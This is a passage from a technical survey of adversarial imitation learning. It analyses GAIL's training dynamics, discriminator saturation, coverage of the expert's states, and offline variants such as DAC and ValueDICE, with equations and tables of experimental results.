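Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts future rewards. After the discriminator changes, the value function still partly predicts the old rewards. In the game xy, this kind of delay roughly doubles the rate at which the players spiral outwards, even when it lasts only one step (third row of the table). Delays in real training can be much longer. If an agent stores a separate value for each state and updates it only from the next state's value, a change in a reward 50 steps ahead takes about 50 rounds of updates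 to affect the current state's value.

Policy gradients are also noisy, and in a rotating game nothing pulls the players back after noise moves them away from the solution. Suppose alternating players start exactly at the solution, and each gradient contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps of size 0.1, they are typically about 1.4 away from the solution, and this distance keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps.

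The discriminator's training data also shift as the policy changes. In the corridor example, the hesitant agent errs only by waiting in A. Correcting this raises the share of time it spends in C from 0.736 to 0.810, so more of the agent's data come from C even though its behavior there is the same. Guan and colleagues note that ordinary min-max theory assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. GAIL's samples come from a changing policy, and successive samples in a trajectory are correlated.

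### GAIL as a system of differential equations

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, used control theory to study GAIL's oscillations. They treated the discriminator and policy as tables that can take any values, and let the training steps become infinitely small. With D defined as before (their paper uses the opposite label), the equations are

dD(s,a)/dt = ρ_E(s,a)/D(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))

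dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ_π(s) A(s,a).

Here ρ_π(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and A is the advantage under the reward −log(1 − D) − λ log π, where −λ log π is the entropy bonus.

In the desired state, π = π_E and D = ½ everywhere. The first equation is then zero, but the second is generally not zero if λ > 0, because the entropy bonus still favours some actions over others. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and model capacity.

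Their theorem is correct, but it describes the objective more than the training procedure. Suppose the expert at a junction turns left 90% of the time and right 10%. When the agent matches the expert and the discriminator outputs D = ½, the reward is log 2 + 0.105λ for a left turn and log 2 + 2.303λ for a right turn, where λ is the entropy weight, so the agent starts to turn right more often. With λ = 0.1, GAIL's objective has its minimum at 86% left turns, and an agent that settles there has converged correctly. With λ = 0.001, the minimum is at 89.96%.

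If λ = 0, the desired state is an equilibrium, as Luo and colleagues also prove. The theorem therefore does not apply to most of Ho and Ermon's experiments, which set λ to zero. Any oscillation in those experiments would have to come from rotation, delay, noise or the limits of the networks.

### The controller and its one-step proof

A controller is an extra term that steers a system towards a chosen state. To design one, Luo and colleagues cut each trajectory to a single step, so that the agent's actions no longer affect which states it visits. Each state-action pair then has its own two equations. Let c be the probability of the state, y the agent's probability of the action and E the expert's:

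dD/dt = cE/D − cy/(1 − D)

dy/dt = −c log(1 − D) − cλ log y − cλ.

Their controller adds −k(D − ½) to the first equation, which pulls the discriminator towards ½. To the second it adds

cλ log E + c log ½ + cλ + α(y/E − 1),

where k and α are adjustable constants. The policy equation becomes

dy/dt = −c log(2(1 − D)) − cλ log(y/E) + α(y/E − 1),

which is zero at the desired state. The controller has replaced the entropy bonus with a term in log(y/E) that pulls the agent directly towards the expert's action probabilities.

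To test stability, write δD and δy for small deviations from the desired state. They follow

dδD/dt = −(8cE + k) δD − 2c δy

dδy/dt = 2c δD − ((cλ − α)/E) δy.

A two-by-two system converges if the sum of its diagonal entries (the trace) is negative and its determinant is positive. Both hold if k > 0 and α < cλ, so a system that starts close enough to the desired state will converge to it. The published determinant has a sign error in the term 4c², which makes the stated conditions stricter than necessary but does not change the conclusion.

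A larger problem is that the one-step equations do not require action probabilities to sum to one. With λ = 0 and D = ½, the uncontrolled policy equation gives dy/dt = c log 2 for every action, so all the probabilities rise together. The general equations avoid this error because the advantage removes any reward that all actions share. In a policy network, a softmax output ensures that the probabilities sum to one.

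Enforcing the constraint here means subtracting the average change over all actions. At the junction, with λ = 0, c = 1 and no controller, the corrected equations have eigenvalues of about −6.9 and −0.54 ± 1.42i. All have negative real parts, so an agent starting near the expert's policy converges to it through shrinking oscillations. The damping comes from the 8cE term in the discriminator's equation, and it weakens for actions the expert rarely takes. One-step GAIL can therefore be stable without the controller, and part of the controller only cancels terms that the constraint would have removed.

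### What C-GAIL does in practice

The policy half of the controller needs the expert's action probabilities, which the agent is supposed to learn, so C-GAIL uses only the discriminator half. It subtracts (k/2)(D − ½)², averaged over expert and agent pairs, from the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues say that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one-step problems. It also leaves the policy equation unchanged, so by their theorem the expert's policy is still not an equilibrium when λ > 0. The penalty does add damping, like the penalty on y in the game xy.

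The penalty clearly helped in experiments. Luo and colleagues added it to GAIL-DAC, a version of GAIL that uses a replay buffer, and trained with four demonstrations and five random seeds. The table lists the final return, with its standard deviation, and the number of updates, in millions, needed to reach 95% of the maximum return.

| Task | Return without penalty | Return with penalty | Updates without | Updates with |
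|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Walker | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced the range of oscillation about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker. By the end of training, the agent's states were also less than half as far from the expert's on all five tasks in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other.

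Adding the penalty to the original GAIL raised the average return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert. It helped less on the other four tasks, where GAIL was already close to the expert. Behavioural cloning did as well as C-GAIL or slightly better on those four, so they are a weak test of whether adversarial training is worthwhile. The results changed little for k between 0.1 and 10.

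Results on five Atari games, with ten runs each, were more mixed. The return rose from −7 to 429 on Q*bert, where the expert scored 599, and from 13,943 to 23,913 on Hero, where the expert scored 27,814. It fell slightly on Seaquest. On Pong, C-GAIL scored 0.3 and the expert 21.3, so something other than a lack of damping was limiting the agent's performance.

The penalty can also lower returns while improving imitation. DiffAIL, whose discriminator uses a diffusion model, scored 5,143 on Ant after training on one demonstration. With the penalty, it scored 4,207, much closer to the expert's 4,228.

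### When convergence is provable

Several proofs show that GAIL converges under stronger assumptions. Chen and colleagues study rewards of the form θ·g(s,a), where g is a fixed set of features, and subtract a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² from the objective. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Alternating updates then reach a stationary point, where gradient steps no longer change either player, but the agent's policy at that point may not match the expert's.

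Their proof also requires the policy to move much more slowly than the reward. The policy's step size can be at most μ/(30L + 5) times the reward's, where μ is the penalty weight and L measures how quickly the policy's gradient can change. With L = 1 and the μ = 0.3 used in their experiments, the policy's step size must be over 100 times smaller than the reward's.

Chen and colleagues tested fixed-feature and neural-network rewards on Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper. The neural-network reward, which the theorem does not cover, performed slightly better, but its training tended to be unstable and took longer to converge.

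Guan and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy, not just to a stationary point. Their main results assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy with a separate probability for each action in each state. The objective then satisfies gradient dominance, which means that some small change improves any policy that is not optimal, so training cannot get stuck at a bad stationary point. The reward can be nonlinear, but the objective must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters. With a neural network reward, a penalty makes the objective strongly concave only if it outweighs the network's curvature. The algorithm must also nearly solve for the best reward before every policy step.

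Ordinary projected policy gradients need a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁴ to reach an error of ε. TRPO reduces this to 1/ε³, and adding an entropy bonus reduces it to 1/ε². The last result is consistent with C-GAIL's theorem because the entropy bonus changes which policy is optimal. With the reward penalty, the agent can fall short of the expert under the worst-case reward by up to ε plus the penalty's largest possible value. A weaker penalty tightens this bound but requires smaller steps.

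*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) analyzes training with neural networks for both the policy and the reward. The networks have two layers and are so wide that they behave almost like linear models during training. The required width grows at least as fast as T⁶ for T iterations, so 100 iterations would need 10¹² hidden units, ignoring constants. The proof also restricts the transitions and limits the density ratio between the expert and every policy produced during training, so the agent must cover the expert throughout. The method avoids most of the delay in the value function by refitting it after every reward update.

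Both global theorems bound the average error over all the policies produced during training, so they guarantee nothing about an agent that uses only the final policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore output a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it from start to finish. Averaging makes a large difference in the game xy. Over 1,000 alternating steps of size 0.1, the average values of x and y are both within about 0.02 of zero, while the current point stays about 1 away from the origin.

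## What happens when agent and expert visit different states

Early in training, an agent spends most of its time in states that the expert never visits. The divergences from the earlier sections behave differently here, and some stop guiding the agent.

### Which coverage each divergence needs

As in the corridor example, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) is infinite if the agent visits even one pair that the expert never visits, so it is finite only if the expert covers the agent. The reverse divergence, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), is finite only if the agent covers the expert. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because it compares each distribution with their average, which covers both. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, so it needs no coverage.

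| Measure | Coverage needed for a finite value | Value when supports are separate |
|---|---|---|
| KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), forward | Agent covers expert | ∞ |
| KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), reverse | Expert covers agent | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | None | log 2 |
| Total variation | None | 1 |
| Wasserstein | None | Grows with the distance between them |

Suppose the agent's position is uniform between 0 and 1, and the expert's is uniform between a and a + 1. For a between 0 and 1, the intervals share the stretch from a to 1. Both densities equal 1 there, so this stretch adds nothing to the divergence. On the rest of the agent's interval, which has length a, the agent's density is twice the average of the two densities. The agent's term is therefore a log 2. The expert's term is the same by symmetry, so

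JS = ½ a log 2 + ½ a log 2 = a log 2.

Once a reaches 1, the intervals no longer overlap and the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2. The Wasserstein distance is always a, because every point has to move by a. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions for any a above zero.

| Shift a | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein | Agent samples inside the expert's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
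| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.693 | 10 | 0% |

When a is between 0 and 1, the ideal discriminator outputs 0 where only the agent goes, ½ where the intervals overlap, and 1 where only the expert goes. Its logit is constant within each of these regions, at −∞, 0 and +∞ respectively, and jumps at the boundaries.

A flat discriminator stops an image GAN from learning, because the generator improves by following the discriminator's slope. GAIL's policy gradient compares the rewards of different samples, so it can learn from a reward that is flat except for a jump. At a = 0.5, half of the agent's samples receive log 2 and the other half receive zero, so the agent moves towards the overlap. It still learns nothing about positions above 1 until it tries them. At a = 1 or more, every sample receives zero, so the agent can no longer tell from the reward that position 0.9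 is closer to the expert than position 0.1.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved the general result behind this example. If two distributions have separate, bounded supports, some smooth discriminator classifies them perfectly and has zero slope at every sample. The same holds, except on a negligible set, if the supports are surfaces that cross without lining up. In both cases, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, even if the supports are extremely close. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) illustrates this with two parallel lines, whose Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for any gap between them, while their Wasserstein distance equals the gap.

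Continuous control can produce the same problem without any visible gap. Suppose an expert always steers at exactly 0 and the agent's steering angle follows a narrow Gaussian centred on 0. The agent has zero probability of choosing exactly 0, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 however narrow the Gaussian is. A real discriminator cannot represent a spike at a single angle because its steepness is limited, so it usually gives the agent a smoother reward than an ideal discriminator would.

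Arjovsky and Bottou also tested how quickly a discriminator can become nearly perfect. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the images looked good. After 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

### Discriminator saturation in control

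A discriminator saturates when it separates expert from agent so well that its reward no longer guides the agent. If every action earns the same reward c, the expected policy gradient in a state is

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) c = c ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. A sampled gradient is still nonzero, but it consists only of noise.

When the discriminator is close to saturation, the function that converts its logits to rewards matters. For logits of −10 and −12, GAIL's rewards are 0.000045 and 0.000006, while AIRL's rewards still differ by 2. The larger difference helps only if the discriminator gives higher logits to behaviour that is closer to the expert's, and it can fail to do this even when it classifies every agent sample with high confidence.

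Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues gave an early report of this problem in control in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017). They treated high discriminator accuracy as the first sign of instability. The reward became flat, and TRPO's gradient vanished.

The discriminator can also saturate when the supports overlap, if it memorises the expert's recordings. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) analyses this problem for GANs.

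### Adversarial motion priors and NEAR

Several studies of saturation use adversarial motion priors (AMP), which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for simulated characters. AMP's discriminator compares short state transitions from recorded motion clips with the agent's transitions, so the recordings don't need to include actions. The discriminator's output gives a style reward, which AMP can combine with a task reward:

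r = w_task r_task + w_style r_style.

A character can then earn reward both for reaching a target and for moving like the person in the recordings.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's test on AMP. They trained a humanoid to walk from 74 motion clips, paused the agent after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its slope and its output for the agent's motions both fell towards zero.

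In another test, researchers paused the agent's training after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the existing discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely, but less for policies that had trained longer. If an agent learned from such rewards, its score could rise or fall even if its behaviour stayed the same.

These tests show that a discriminator can easily separate the two sets of motions, but they don't show that AMP saturates in normal use, where the agent keeps changing. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods perform about as well as the alternative they propose. They suggest that the discriminator's changing inputs may keep it from becoming perfect.

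Their alternative, NEAR, learns a reward from the expert's data before the agent starts training. It adds Gaussian noise to the expert's transitions and trains a network to point from each noisy transition back to the original. This method, called denoising score matching, estimates the slope of the noisy data's log-density. For a single expert point x_E and noise of standard deviation σ, that log-density is

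−‖x − x_E‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

Adding noise spreads the expert's distribution so that it covers the agent's. The reward then rises steadily towards the expert from any distance, even where a discriminator's reward might be flat.

A large σ guides the agent even when it is far from the expert, but blurs the details of the motion. NEAR therefore learns rewards for 50 noise levels, from σ = 20 down to 0.01. It starts with the largest level, moves to a smaller one when the agent's return rises enough, and moves back to a larger one if the return drops.

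Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six motions, with five training runs each. The table gives the average pose error (lower is better).

| Motion | Expert clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

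NEAR came closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions, but its pose error was clearly worse with only one clip. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to NEAR having to estimate the expert's whole distribution from so little data, while AMP only has to classify samples. NEAR's reward also changes abruptly when the noise level switches, and the agent's return often drops at those points. So NEAR was not consistently better than AMP, even though its reward has a slope everywhere.

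### Motion data that no robot can reproduce

Sometimes the expert's data contain states that no agent could reach. To imitate a person, a robot needs a version of the recorded motion that fits its body. Simple conversion methods, known as kinematic retargeting, match the poses but ignore the forces. In the converted motion, feet can slide or sink into the ground, and movements can exceed the motors' limits. Such data violate the Bellman flow constraints, so no policy has an occupancy measure that matches them.

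Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *PDM* that the discriminator can use these defects to identify the reference motion. The agent's reward then stays low however well it imitates the rest of the motion. Their method, Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching (PDM), trains two policies at once. One tracks the reference motion in the simulator, and its movements replace the converted recordings as the discriminator's expert data. The other, the agent that the researchers deploy, performs the task and earns reward for resembling the tracking policy.

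The researchers compared PDM with AMP and with AMP-Rollout, which first trains a tracking policy and then uses one recording of its motion as the expert data. They used 12 motion clips across three simulated characters and robots, with three runs per setting.

| Result on 12 clips | AMP-Rollout | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tracking error than AMP | 6 clips | 7 clips |
| Smaller gap between expert and agent logits than AMP | 10 clips | 12 clips |

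Executable data helped most with cartwheels and kick combinations. It made little difference for running and walking, where the robot could already perform the converted motion. The logit gap allows only a rough comparison between methods because each has its own discriminator. Reducing the gap also did not always improve tracking.

Another experiment suggests that the lack of variation in the expert data may matter more than the physical defects. Zhang and colleagues used a trained tracking policy for a running motion as the expert and varied the random noise in its actions, while the agent's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. Without expert noise, the discriminator's logits for expert and agent first came together and then separated sharply, much as they did with AMP, even though all the data came from the simulator. When the expert's noise was also 0.05, the logits stayed close to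 zero and the discriminator's average loss was near log 2, about the same as guessing. The noise broadened the expert's support so that it covered more of the agent's.

The agent tracked the motion best at a noise level of 0.03, not at 0.05, where the discriminator was most confused. At 0.1, the tracking policy failed every time. When the tracking policy was trained only to resemble the agent, with no reward for following the reference, both policies failed the task. The discriminator reward was still about 0.69, its value when the discriminator outputs ½ because it cannot tell the two policies apart.

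A PDM agent controlling a real 42 kg humanoid robot climbed a platform 0.56 m high, 40% higher than the one in the reference motion, without sensing the platform's height. AMP never learned the climb in simulation with the same simple task reward. Zhang and colleagues mention saturation as a possible reason.

### Stable training with poor play

A discriminator near chance does not necessarily mean the agent has learned to imitate. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL in a simulator of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to push a ball into the opponent's goal. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%. Both values were near chance, but the agent drifted passively towards the centre of the board and put its peg in its own goal in about 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning.

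To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers took expert data and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. With GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), moving from the farthest distance to the closest would raise the reward by only 0.05.

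Sohm and colleagues do not conclude that this narrow range caused the poor play, because their experiment has a confounding factor. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 m/s, while the agent could command up to 1 m/s and did so on 99.65% of steps. A speed threshold should therefore have separated the two almost perfectly, so the low accuracy probably reflects a poorly trained discriminator rather than a close match between agent and expert. The researchers had also paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on agent samples exceeded 75%, which limited how well it could learn this difference.

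### Reaching the states that earn reward

Even if the discriminator correctly scores the expert's states as good, the agent can face a hard search for them, because it earns their reward only after reaching them.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible paths ends in a reward. An agent that chooses at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case, standard inverse reinforcement learning needs on the order of at least |A|^T interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. The demonstrations already contain the expert's path, but the standard method uses them only to choose the reward, not to guide the agent's search.

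*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that lowering the reward everywhere off the expert's path does not solve this problem, because a standard algorithm still has to try the other paths to learn that their rewards are low.

Exploration in GAIL is often easier than in this worst case, where the only reward is at the end of a path. An ideal GAIL discriminator rewards each expert action along the path, so the agent can find the path one step at a time. Some steps can go unrewarded if the demonstrations omit them or if the discriminator makes mistakes in states with little data.

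The reward also changes during training. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each new reward only has to score the expert above the agent's previous policies, so some other behaviour, unlike the expert's, may score higher than both. An agent that searches for the best policy under every reward can waste effort on such behaviour, then start again when the reward changes.

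### Restarting the agent in expert states

Swamy and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting the agent in states from the demonstrations. Near the end of the expert's path, the agent has only a few choices left to explore. They propose two algorithms:

- **Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP)** works backwards. It starts the agent in the expert's states at the last step and learns what to do there. It then moves one step earlier and learns that decision, using the later decisions it has already learned.
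- **No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM)** learns a single policy for all steps. It picks a random time, starts the agent in an expert state from that time, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end. The resulting scores show which actions to make more likely.

For either algorithm, the number of interactions needed in one iteration to reach an error of ε grows as

T³ |A|² / ε²,

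multiplied by a term that depends on the sizes of the policy and reward classes. With two actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, this expression is 4 × 10⁸, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰.

Restarts make the training data cover the expert's states, but the deployed agent starts from the ordinary initial state and may reach other states. In the worst case, its return therefore falls short of the expert's by a gap proportional to εT². Behavioural cloning has the same worst-case rate, while the gap for standard inverse reinforcement learning is proportional to εT if it solves its search problem.

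The new algorithms can still do better than cloning because they observe what happens after each action. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the goal is to stay in the top two and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the agent's policy at the second step sometimes moves down by mistake. Cloning keeps the agent in the middle at the first step, as the expert does, so the mistake puts it in the bottom row for the rest of the task. MMDP tries the later steps, detects this mistake and moves the agent up at the first step. The mistake then only takes the agent back to the middle.

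FILTER, their practical version, starts from an expert state with probability α and otherwise starts normally. Its bound is the smaller of ε₁T² and ε₂T, where ε₁ is the error from expert starts and ε₂ is the error from normal starts. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on this mixture of starts keeps either error small, because low error on a mixture does not guarantee low error on each part.

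FILTER was tested on simulated robots and a large maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, with 25 demonstrations per task and ten runs. On the robot tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER learned faster than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. On the robot tasks, it worked best to start half the episodes in expert states and half in the normal start states, probably because the agent also had to learn to accelerate from rest. Starting only in expert states worked best in the mazes, where exploration was harder.

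Expert restarts require a simulator or another system that can be set to any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but a real robot usually cannot start halfway through a jump. Diwan and colleagues started every character in a random expert state, and Zhang and colleagues also allowed such starts. Any saturation they found therefore arose even though these starts helped their agents reach the expert's states.

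### Learning from expert transitions without restarts

Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning keeps the ordinary starting states and adds the demonstrations to the data for policy search. Ren and colleagues based it on the observation that the agent only has to do as well as the expert, on average, over the rewards that arise during training, and does not need the best policy for each one.

Their guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose training produces N policies π₁, …, π_N for rewards f₁, …, f_N, and let J(π, f) be the expected return of π under f. Let G be the agent's average shortfall:

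G = (1/N) Σ_i [ J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ].

If the method that chooses the rewards is nearly as good at exposing shortfalls as the best single reward in hindsight, no reward can show an average shortfall much larger than G. This includes the true reward r, provided that it belongs to the allowed class. The mixture π̄, which picks one of the N policies at random, therefore satisfies

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ G + δT,

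where δ is the average per-step error in choosing the rewards and shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The agent's own error enters only as a comparison with the expert, so it never has to search for an unrelated policy that scores higher.

Ren and colleagues propose two algorithms that use this result. HyPE learns the value function Q from a mixture of agent and expert transitions. In the 20-step example, the expert's final move is already in the data, so Q can assign it a high value before the agent has ever reached it. Further updates carry that value back along the expert's path to the start. The agent then tries the path and learns from its own experience whether nearby actions are as good as Q predicts. HyPER also learns a model of the transitions from the mixed data, so it can restart the agent in expert states inside that model without resetting the real environment.

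On continuous control tasks, both algorithms needed less interaction than GAIL-style methods and consistently outperformed FILTER. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees on the amount of interaction are weaker than those for real restarts. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) found a similar benefit on MuJoCo tasks from adding expert transitions to the replay buffer. It also used the expert's recorded next action to estimate future value, because an untrained agent's choice would often make the expert's states look worse than they are.

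Mixing in expert data this way requires recordings that include the expert's actions in a form the agent can use. AMP's motion clips contain only states, so HyPE cannot learn from them without first estimating the missing actions.

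## Coverage when learning from logged data

GAIL needs new data from the agent after every update. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that training can take up to 25 million steps on MuJoCo tasks. A simulator can supply these easily, but a robot taking ten steps a second would have to run for 29 days without a break.

Data from a replay buffer or a fixed log could replace much of this interaction, but GAIL's discriminator needs samples from the current ρ_π, which neither source provides.

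### A discriminator trained on past agents

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) uses the buffer anyway. Its discriminator compares expert pairs with buffer pairs, whose distribution ρ_R is a mixture of those produced by the agent's policies so far. The ideal logit is then log(ρ_E/ρ_R) instead of log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

At the junction from earlier sections, the expert turns left 90% of the time. Suppose the agent has just learned to do the same, but half the buffer dates from when it turned each way equally often. Left turns make up 70% of the buffer, so the ideal logit is 0.25 for a left turn and −1.10 for a right turn. The agent already matches the expert, but these rewards push it to turn left even more.

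Weighting each buffer pair by ρ_π/ρ_R would correct the comparison. Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weights could make the discriminator's updates very noisy, and they found that DAC worked well without them. DAC trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and scores stored transitions with the latest discriminator. On average, it needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment.

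DAC probably works because the mismatch tends to shrink. If the policy settles, the buffer fills with data from nearly identical policies and ρ_R approaches ρ_π. Until then, old data delay the discriminator's response, much as an outdated value function delays the agent's response. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* argues that DAC isn't guaranteed to match the expert, especially when the buffer's data differ greatly from the current policy's. The mismatch need not shrink with a fixed log, because the log gains no data from newer policies.

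### How ValueDICE removes the agent's samples

The same paper introduced ValueDICE, which rewrites the objective so that it no longer contains an average over ρ_π. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the KL divergence:

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = min_x { log E_{ρ_E}[e^x] − E_{ρ_π}[x] }

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant. Only the second average needs the agent's samples. ValueDICE replaces x with the difference between a function ν and its discounted value one step later:

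x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy chooses there. Along a trajectory, each −γν(s′,a′) cancels the ν from the next step, just as the potentials cancelled in the first section. Only the starting value remains:

E_{ρ_π}[x] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

The agent's problem becomes

max_π min_ν { log E_{ρ_E}[exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] }.

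This needs expert transitions, starting states and the agent's choice of action in given states. Computing those choices takes no interaction with the environment.

We can check the formula by reversing the roles in the corridor, so that the expert is the hesitant robot and the agent always goes forward. The divergence is log 1.1, or 0.095, and x equals 0.095 on every pair the agent visits. Its discounted sum, ν, is 0.95 at the start. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.095 again, and the first term of the objective is zero. ν therefore acts as a value function for the log ratio, and the agent learns to choose actions that make ν small.

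The change of variables removes the need for the agent's samples, but not the need for coverage. It assumes that log(ρ_π/ρ_E) is bounded, so the expert must cover the agent. With the original roles in the corridor, it doesn't. Adding some replay data to both sides helps, and in practice ValueDICE minimises

KL( (1 − α)ρ_π + αρ_R ‖ (1 − α)ρ_E + αρ_R ), with α = 0.1.

If the buffer contains the hesitant agent's own data, the ratio for waiting in A falls from infinity to 10. Replay data also record what happens outside the demonstrations, so the agent can learn to return to the expert's path.

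In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object that this mixing changes the original matching problem. The minimum is still at ρ_π = ρ_E, but if the agent cannot match the expert exactly, the mixed divergence may favour a different policy than the original divergence does.

Sun and colleagues also point out that the formula takes a logarithm and an exponential of averages, so gradients from small batches are biased. The ValueDICE paper acknowledges this and reports that correcting the bias in the logarithm made almost no difference. The third criticism is that the change of variables implicitly assumes that samples come strictly from a stationary state-action distribution, which is rarely true in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports tests of ValueDICE on HalfCheetah demonstrations from different reinforcement-learning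 algorithms. The results depended on the demonstrations, and ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every MuJoCo task except Walker, while GAIL made no progress in the same number of steps. ValueDICE also outperformed cloning when it could not interact with the environment. But Li and colleagues' results for well-regularised cloning suggest that these tasks are a weak test of how agents behave outside the demonstrated states.

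### Splitting the divergence around the log

A fixed log can supply some of those missing states. To bring its distribution ρ_O into the objective, multiply and divide the density ratio by ρ_O:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_π log( (ρ_π/ρ_O) · (ρ_O/ρ_E) )

= KL(ρ_π‖ρ_O) + E_{ρ_π}[ log(ρ_O/ρ_E) ]

Minimising this is the same as maximising

E_{ρ_π}[ r(s,a) ] − KL(ρ_π‖ρ_O), with r = log(ρ_E/ρ_O).

The agent now has an ordinary reward and a penalty for moving away from the logged data. The reward is the logit of a discriminator that separates expert pairs from logged pairs. Neither dataset changes, so the discriminator needs training only once, and the agent's updates cannot cause the circling described in an earlier section.

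With the logit as its reward, DAC maximises only the first term of the decomposition, and ρ_R replaces ρ_O. At the junction, an agent that always turns left earns 0.25, while one that matches the expert earns 0.12. Subtracting the omitted term, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_R), changes these scores to −0.11 and 0, so matching the expert becomes the best choice.

The reward is finite on the expert's pairs only if the logged data covers the expert. Even then, the reward can be hard to estimate. In the first section's example, a pair with expert probability 0.2 made up 0.1% of the data, so its log ratio is log 200, or 5.3. In 1,000 independent logged samples, the pair appears once on average, but it doesn't appear at all with probability 0.999^1000, or 0.37. The estimated ratio is then infinite, but a neural-network discriminator will output a finite value that depends on how it generalises.

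The agent's best distribution depends exponentially on this value. In a one-step task, where the agent can choose any distribution, the objective is largest when ρ_π is proportional to ρ_O e^r, which equals ρ_E if r is correct. If the discriminator's logit for the rare pair is 1 too low, the agent visits that pair 8% of the time instead of 20%.

### OPOLO and DemoDICE

Zhu, Lin and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations*, used the decomposition for demonstrations that record states without actions. Their method, OPOLO, compares transitions from s to s′ and minimises an upper bound:

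KL(ρ_π(s,s′)‖ρ_E(s,s′)) ≤ E_{ρ_π}[ log(ρ_R(s,s′)/ρ_E(s,s′)) ] + KL(ρ_π(s,a)‖ρ_R(s,a))

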